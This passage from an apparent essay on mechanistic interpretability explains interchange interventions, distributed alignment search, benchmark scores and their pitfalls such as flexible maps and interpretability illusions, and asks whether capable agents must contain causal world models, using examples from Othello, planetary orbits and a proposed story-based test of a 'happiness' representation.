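A probe that matched the secret scale would show that a network's internal state contains information about the diamond, but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* constructs a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. As with similarity scores, researchers have to change the state to find out whether the network uses the information. Networks suit this method unusually well because, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers can measure and set every quantity inside a network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or a brain.

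### Swapping part of a network's state

Take a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, stores the subtotal at some location L, and then adds z. As a causal model, this is S = x + y, followed by output = S + z. An interchange intervention tests it in four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It answers 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record its state at L. In the causal model, S is now 9.
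3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the state at L with the recorded one.
4. Compare the new answer with the causal model's, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

An answer of 12 is evidence that L holds the subtotal. If L held the total of all three digits, the answer would be 15. If it held only x, the answer would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. But it would also be 9 if L held only y, so a single swap can't distinguish every alternative. Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source, and the hypothesis predicts the answer for every pair. If the network gives the predicted answer in all these swaps, and in similar swaps for z, the causal model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

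Trained networks seldom pass every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (pairs where the network and the causal model agree after the swap) / (all pairs tested)

A score means little without a baseline. For example, when the answer is yes or no, an arbitrary guess will often agree with the causal model about half the time.

### From blocks of neurons to directions

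The 2021 paper applied this test to networks that predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread." An algorithm produces the correct labels by comparing matching words, then matching phrases, then whole sentences. A network based on BERT, an early language model, got 88 percent of new examples right, and a simpler network got 46 percent. The swaps showed that the BERT-based network partly shared the algorithm's structure, with internal states that acted like comparisons between phrases. They revealed no such structure in the simpler network.

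Those tests replaced whole blocks of neurons, but a network may spread one variable over many neurons that also carry other things. Suppose a state has two neurons, and later layers use the sum of their values for one purpose and the difference for another. The base state is (3, 1), with sum 4 and difference 2, and the source state is (5, 4), with sum 9 and difference 1. We want to give the base state the source's sum without changing its difference. Replacing only the first neuron gives (5, 1), with sum 6 and difference 4. The state we want is (5.5, 3.5), with sum 9 and difference 2. To get it, we rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that one axis measures the sum, swap the value on that axis, and rotate back.

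Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced a method in 2023 that finds such rotations, called distributed alignment search (DAS). *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) gives its formula, which for one source input amounts to

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀ R h_base + P₁ R h_source)

Here R is the rotation, P₁ keeps the k coordinates that the researchers want to swap, and P₀ keeps the others. The network and the causal model stay fixed. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, training changes only the alignment, until the network's answers after a swap match the causal model's. The researchers then measure the IIA on a separate set of examples.

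One of the first tests of DAS used a small network that took four objects as input. The network was trained to output whether the questions "are the first two equal?" and "are the last two equal?" had the same answer. DAS found directions in the network that behaved like the two intermediate answers.

Wu and colleagues then applied the idea to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). Their version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates to swap. Alpaca had to say whether a price fell between two bounds. The causal model that fitted best had two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the price was above the lower bound and one for whether it was below the upper bound. The match held when the wording of the instructions changed. This was encouraging because the researchers had found a human-readable model in a network they hadn't trained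 for the purpose.

### How well do the matches hold up?

By 2025, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues had described most of the field's methods as forms of causal abstraction, including sparse autoencoders and steering, which pushes a network's state in a chosen direction. This common language made the methods easier to compare, but researchers still used different tasks and scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore tested several methods on the same variables in *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

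One hypothesis was that language models add two-digit numbers the way children learn to, by carrying the one. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If researchers replace the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second, the model's answer to the first should change from 42 to 32.

The table gives the percentage of correct swaps in Llama-3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. The first column of scores comes from replacing the whole state at one position in the text.

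| Variable | Whole state, best layer | DAS, average over layers | DAS, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a multiple-choice question | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Position of that answer in the list | 68 | 77 | 91 |
| Continent a city is on | 62 | 75 | 83 |
| Language spoken in a city | 57 | 63 | 70 |
| Country a city is in | 53 | 58 | 64 |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 45 | 54 | 65 |

The questions about cities are a good test of whether a method isolates one variable. In half the cases the swap should change the answer, and in the other half it should leave the answer unchanged because the question concerns a different attribute. Replacing the whole state changes every attribute at once, so it gets little more than half of the cases right.

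The results were weakest for the carry variable. Llama-3.1 gets 96 percent of the sums right, but Mueller and colleagues found little evidence of one. In Gemma-2, a smaller model, the scores were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a way that a rotation can't isolate. They also found that features from sparse autoencoders matched the variables no better than individual neurons did.

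Another team then added non-linear steps to DAS for a public competition. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that the best score for a city's country in Llama-3.1 rose from 64 to 79 percent, while the best score for the carry stayed at 65 percent. Arad and colleagues warn that a more flexible method might itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the network.

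A network may also solve a task with an algorithm that people wouldn't have guessed. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, where a mathematician might expect arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. A low score for one causal model therefore doesn't rule out every readable model, since researchers may have tested the wrong one.

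### If the map may be any function

The warning about flexible methods has a theorem behind it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any reversible function in place of a rotation, they can match any algorithm to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer's state still determines the input exactly.
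- At every layer, some state produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The theorem depends mainly on the first two assumptions. If a state determines the input that produced it, a complex enough map can recover that input, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and choose a new state that makes the network give that output. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network. The theorem covers only states that come from running actual inputs, possibly combined by earlier swaps. These are also the states that DAS tests in practice.

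Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned. In one task, a language model has to complete a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct completion is "Juana". The candidate algorithm has an inner variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, the IIA was 100 percent in untrained language models with random weights, and it was also high in small trained models that couldn't do the task. On the task with four objects, the IIA was over 80 percent in random networks.

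This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. It is a serious problem for carrying values over, because someone using a flexible map could find a "happiness" variable in an AI that has learned nothing about what makes people happy.

One reply is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on sentences with names it hadn't seen in training, its accuracy was low, so part of the 100 percent accuracy came from learning facts about particular names. The map did work on new examples with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test isn't enough. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs.

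Another reply is to allow only rotations. Their scores rose roughly as the language model learned the task, while the most flexible maps scored near perfect from the start of training. Sutter and colleagues lean towards rotations for this reason, but they can't justify the preference formally. Rotations could miss a variable that a network stores in a curved or tangled form, which researchers have found in small networks trained to repeat sequences. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found such a form with a causal role in a large pretrained language model, though some variables in these models need several dimensions.

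Recent studies combine these replies. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses a rotation and counts only the margin by which its directions outperform random ones. It also checks predictions that a merely flexible map would not be expected to satisfy, such as that directions learned on one type of example will work on another. These checks make a false match much less likely, but they don't resolve a problem with rotations themselves.

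### Directions that the network doesn't connect

Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2024 as an "interpretability illusion". In a small example, a state has two numbers, (a, b). The number a records whether the subject of a sentence is male (−1) or female (+1), but later layers don't use it. The number b controls the output, but is always 0 in ordinary use. The base state is (−1, 0) and the source state is (1, 0).

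Swapping a doesn't change the output, because later layers ignore a. Swapping b doesn't either, because b is 0 in both states. But swapping along the diagonal between them turns the base state into (0, 1). This carries information from a, which the network ignores, into b, which is normally 0. The output then changes, which can be mistaken for evidence that the network used gender to produce it.

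Wu and colleagues replied that using an ignored direction doesn't make an explanation wrong. A network might store one variable in both a and b, with later layers reading only b. Swapping the whole variable would then require changing a as well, and the explanation would still be correct. The reply seems right, but it applies only if b follows the variable when nobody intervenes, and in the original example b doesn't.

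In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) extend the problem to directions that a network does use. Their first task uses a deliberately absurd rule that male subjects take the verb "is" and female subjects take "are". No competent language model follows this rule, but many have one direction that separates male from female subjects and another that makes a plural verb more likely, and a map can connect the two.

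A small change to the previous example shows why some maps can do this more easily than others. Let b be −1 for a singular verb and +1 for a plural one, so both subjects start with b = −1. The diagonal swap moves (−1, −1) only as far as (0, 0), on the boundary between singular and plural. No rotation can push b any further in this example, but a map that can also stretch the axes can push it well into the plural region. In the language model Pythia, Sutter and colleagues found that rotations had some effect, and that adding a stretch in just two dimensions made the effect strong. They also prove that rotations alone can produce a false match when the groups are far enough apart.

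The same kind of map succeeded on the carry variable in Llama-3.1, where rotations had failed in the benchmark. By the usual standard, this success would count as finding the variable. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, for example, takes a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis.

But deleting the two dimensions that the map had found barely changed Llama's accuracy at addition, from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12 percent on average. Networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this doesn't prove that Llama doesn't use them. A further test gave stronger evidence. The researchers could use the same difference between inputs to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a carry would not do.

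They also mapped what the network does at each point in the two dimensions. For a genuine variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, ordinary inputs lie in the region that produces their own output. For the false matches, the inputs separate along one diagonal and the outputs along the other. This check is useful but depends on an informal idea of when two directions are causally unrelated, which is easy to judge for gender and verb number but harder for two parts of a calculation.

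### More than one correct explanation

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. Suppose the network that adds three digits simply copies x, y and z in its middle layer and adds them in its last layer. DAS can rotate the middle layer so that one axis measures x + y, and swapping the value on that axis gives the answer that the first causal model predicts. DAS can also find an axis for y + z, which fits a different causal model equally well, even though the network computes neither subtotal as a separate step.

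Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that compute logical functions. They found that several algorithms could match the same network, and that one algorithm could match different parts of it.

This does little harm for the digits, because both explanations predict the right total. It would matter if somebody valued the subtotal, because two maps could then give different results for the same plan. Researchers who test a valued variable should therefore search for several maps that fit and see where their results differ, as an AI could do with the pebbles on Mars.

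### A network's computation is not its model of the world

All these tests compare a causal model with the steps a network takes to reach an answer. Carrying values over instead requires a match between a person's model of the world and the one the network encodes. These two comparisons are easy to confuse because both involve causal graphs and abstraction maps.

A network that forecasts storms from a barometer shows the difference. The network receives the reading, estimates the air pressure from it and then predicts whether a storm will come. Its computation runs

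reading → estimated pressure → forecast

In the world, the pressure causes the reading, so the first arrow points the other way. An interchange intervention could fully confirm that the graph describes the network's computation. But anyone who mistook that graph for the network's model of the weather would conclude that, in the network's model, pushing the needle down lowers the pressure.

Researchers have to test the network on interventions in the world to learn what it predicts would happen. They could describe someone pushing a barometer's needle and see whether the network still predicts a storm. They could also swap the network's estimate of the pressure and check whether every forecast that depends on pressure changes, including forecasts about other barometers. The computational graph helps them find which part of the network's state to change, and the predictions then show how that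 part relates to others in the network's model of the world.

The two graphs can coincide. A network that simulates a room second by second may compute causes before effects, much as they occur in the room. But a network that infers hidden facts from evidence will usually work partly backwards, from effects to causes, and most things people value are hidden facts.

### Must a capable agent have a causal model?

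We can map an AI's world model to a human's only if the AI has a world model. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that sufficiently adaptable agents have one. They show that if we know how such an agent would act under enough changes to its environment, we can work out the environment's causal model.

The storm example illustrates the idea. A robot boat can sail, which earns 1 in calm weather and 0 in a storm, or stay in harbour, which earns 0.5. The experimenter tells it that the weather will be calm for certain with probability q, and that otherwise she will force the pressure to be low. If p is the chance of a storm at low pressure, sailing earns on average

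q + (1 − q)(1 − p)

A robot that always chooses the better option switches from staying to sailing when p(1 − q) = 0.5. If it switches at q = 2/7, it is acting on a storm probability of p = 0.5 / (1 − 2/7) = 0.7. If the experimenter repeats the test after pushing the barometer's needle down, this time mixing in certain storms instead of certain calm, she would get 0.22. The difference shows, without anyone looking inside the robot, that it distinguishes a cause of storms from a sign of them.

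The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must do well under a very large set of changes and must know which change has occurred. The best choice can't be the same in every environment. The agent's decision must have no effect on the other variables that determine its utility, just as a boat can't influence the weather. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend the result to decisions that do affect the environment, which include most of what people would want an AI to do. An agent whose choices fall slightly short of the best reveals an approximate model.

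*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) uses goals instead of changes to the environment. An agent might have to choose between making something happen at most r times in 100 attempts and making it happen more than r times. If its choice switches at about r = 70, it is acting as if each attempt succeeds with a probability of about 0.7. Goals that involve more attempts give more accurate estimates. An agent that cares only about the next step need not have a world model.

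These theorems weaken the idea that a very capable AI might act well with no model of the world. But they help less with the pointers problem than they first seem to. The experimenter chooses the variables in advance, so the theorem about changes to the environment recovers a model in those variables and doesn't show which concepts the agent uses. The theorem about goals assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment, which leaves no latent variables to recover. And a model reconstructed from an agent's choices need not exist as a separate part of its network, where designers could connect it to the agent's goals.

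### Othello and orbits

Researchers know the true state of a game, so they can check whether a network trained on it has a model of that state. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal next moves in Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip each other's. The training data contained only lists of moves, but they could recover the board from the network's internal state. When they changed that state to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to fit the new board.

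At first, simple linear probes for "black" and "white" discs did poorly, and only more flexible probes worked well. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then found that linear probes work if they classify discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent). This representation suits the network's task because the rules are the same for both players.

A short rule translates the network's concepts into human terms: a disc is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and white is about to move. The colour depends on both the label and whose turn it is, which is why a simple probe for "black" failed. This is good evidence that a network can have different concepts from people and still represent what people care about. It also matters for the dilemma over flexible maps, because when a simple map fails, researchers may need to try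 different concepts before they allow a more complicated map.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) reports a less encouraging result for planetary orbits. The researchers trained a network on simulated paths of planets, and it learned to predict where a planet would go next. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the network had organised its predictions around Newton's law of gravity, because force depends on the masses and the distance in a simple way. But the formulas that best described the forces it predicted did not resemble Newton's, and they changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

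A network can predict an orbit by continuing the curve from a planet's recent positions, without representing force. Force is a latent variable here, as happiness is in a person's model, so the study is a concrete case of accurate prediction without the latent variable that people would use. Someone might still be able to compute force from the network's state, because the test measures what the network learns easily from a few examples, and this training could miss information present in another form.

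Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. These tended to treat different boards as alike if the same next moves were legal on both. Grouping boards this way is enough to predict moves, but not to identify the state of a particular disc. This is compatible with the earlier probes, which show that information about the whole board is present, because a network may contain a distinction without relying on it when it learns something new.

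### What a direct test would look like

These studies tested digits, prices, cities, grammar, positions in a list and discs on a board, but no variable like a friend's happiness. The nearest case is a sentiment task in *Parasite Features*. A map could change a model's predicted sentiment by using whether a text was about food or entertainment, even though that has nothing to do with whether the writer was pleased.

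Researchers could build a better test from short stories, because they can decide what is true in a story and hide it from some of the characters. In the base story, Tom is unhappy but smiles at work, so his colleague thinks he is happy. Tom's neighbour is also unhappy. In the source story, Tom is happy and looks it, and the other facts are the same. The researchers would find a candidate representation of "Tom is happy" in a language model's state, replace its value for the base story with its value for the source story, and ask the model three questions.

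| What the swapped part really represents | Is Tom's private diary cheerful? | Does his colleague think he is happy? | Is his neighbour happy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | No | Yes | No |
| Tom's happiness | Yes | Yes | No |
| How Tom appears to others | No | Yes | No |
| A generally cheerful tone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the first kind of representation changes the diary without affecting the neighbour. The researchers would also need stories in which Tom is happy but looks miserable, so that his happiness and his colleague's opinion differ in the other direction too. They should find the map on one set of names and situations and test it on another. They should also run the same search on a network with random weights, and check that ordinary stories already lie in the regions that the swap uses. Deleting the candidate representation should make the model worse at answering questions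 about Tom's feelings.

The test would then have to compare the model's predictions with a particular person's. She might expect a happy Tom to sleep better and write more letters, but not to earn more money. For each intervention she can imagine, such as a reconciliation, a pay rise or a drug, researchers could first record her prediction and then check whether the model's "happiness" responds as she predicted. As before, a difference could mean either that she is wrong about happiness or that the map is wrong.

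The test is limited because it relies on stories, which have a right answer where real life often doesn't. A language model could learn what authors usually write about happy characters without modeling real people's feelings well. A follow-up test could use volunteers who report their moods privately, with the same gaps as before. The language models in the benchmark are also small by 2026 standards, with at most 8 billion parameters, so a map that works in one of them would have to pass the same tests again in a more capable system.
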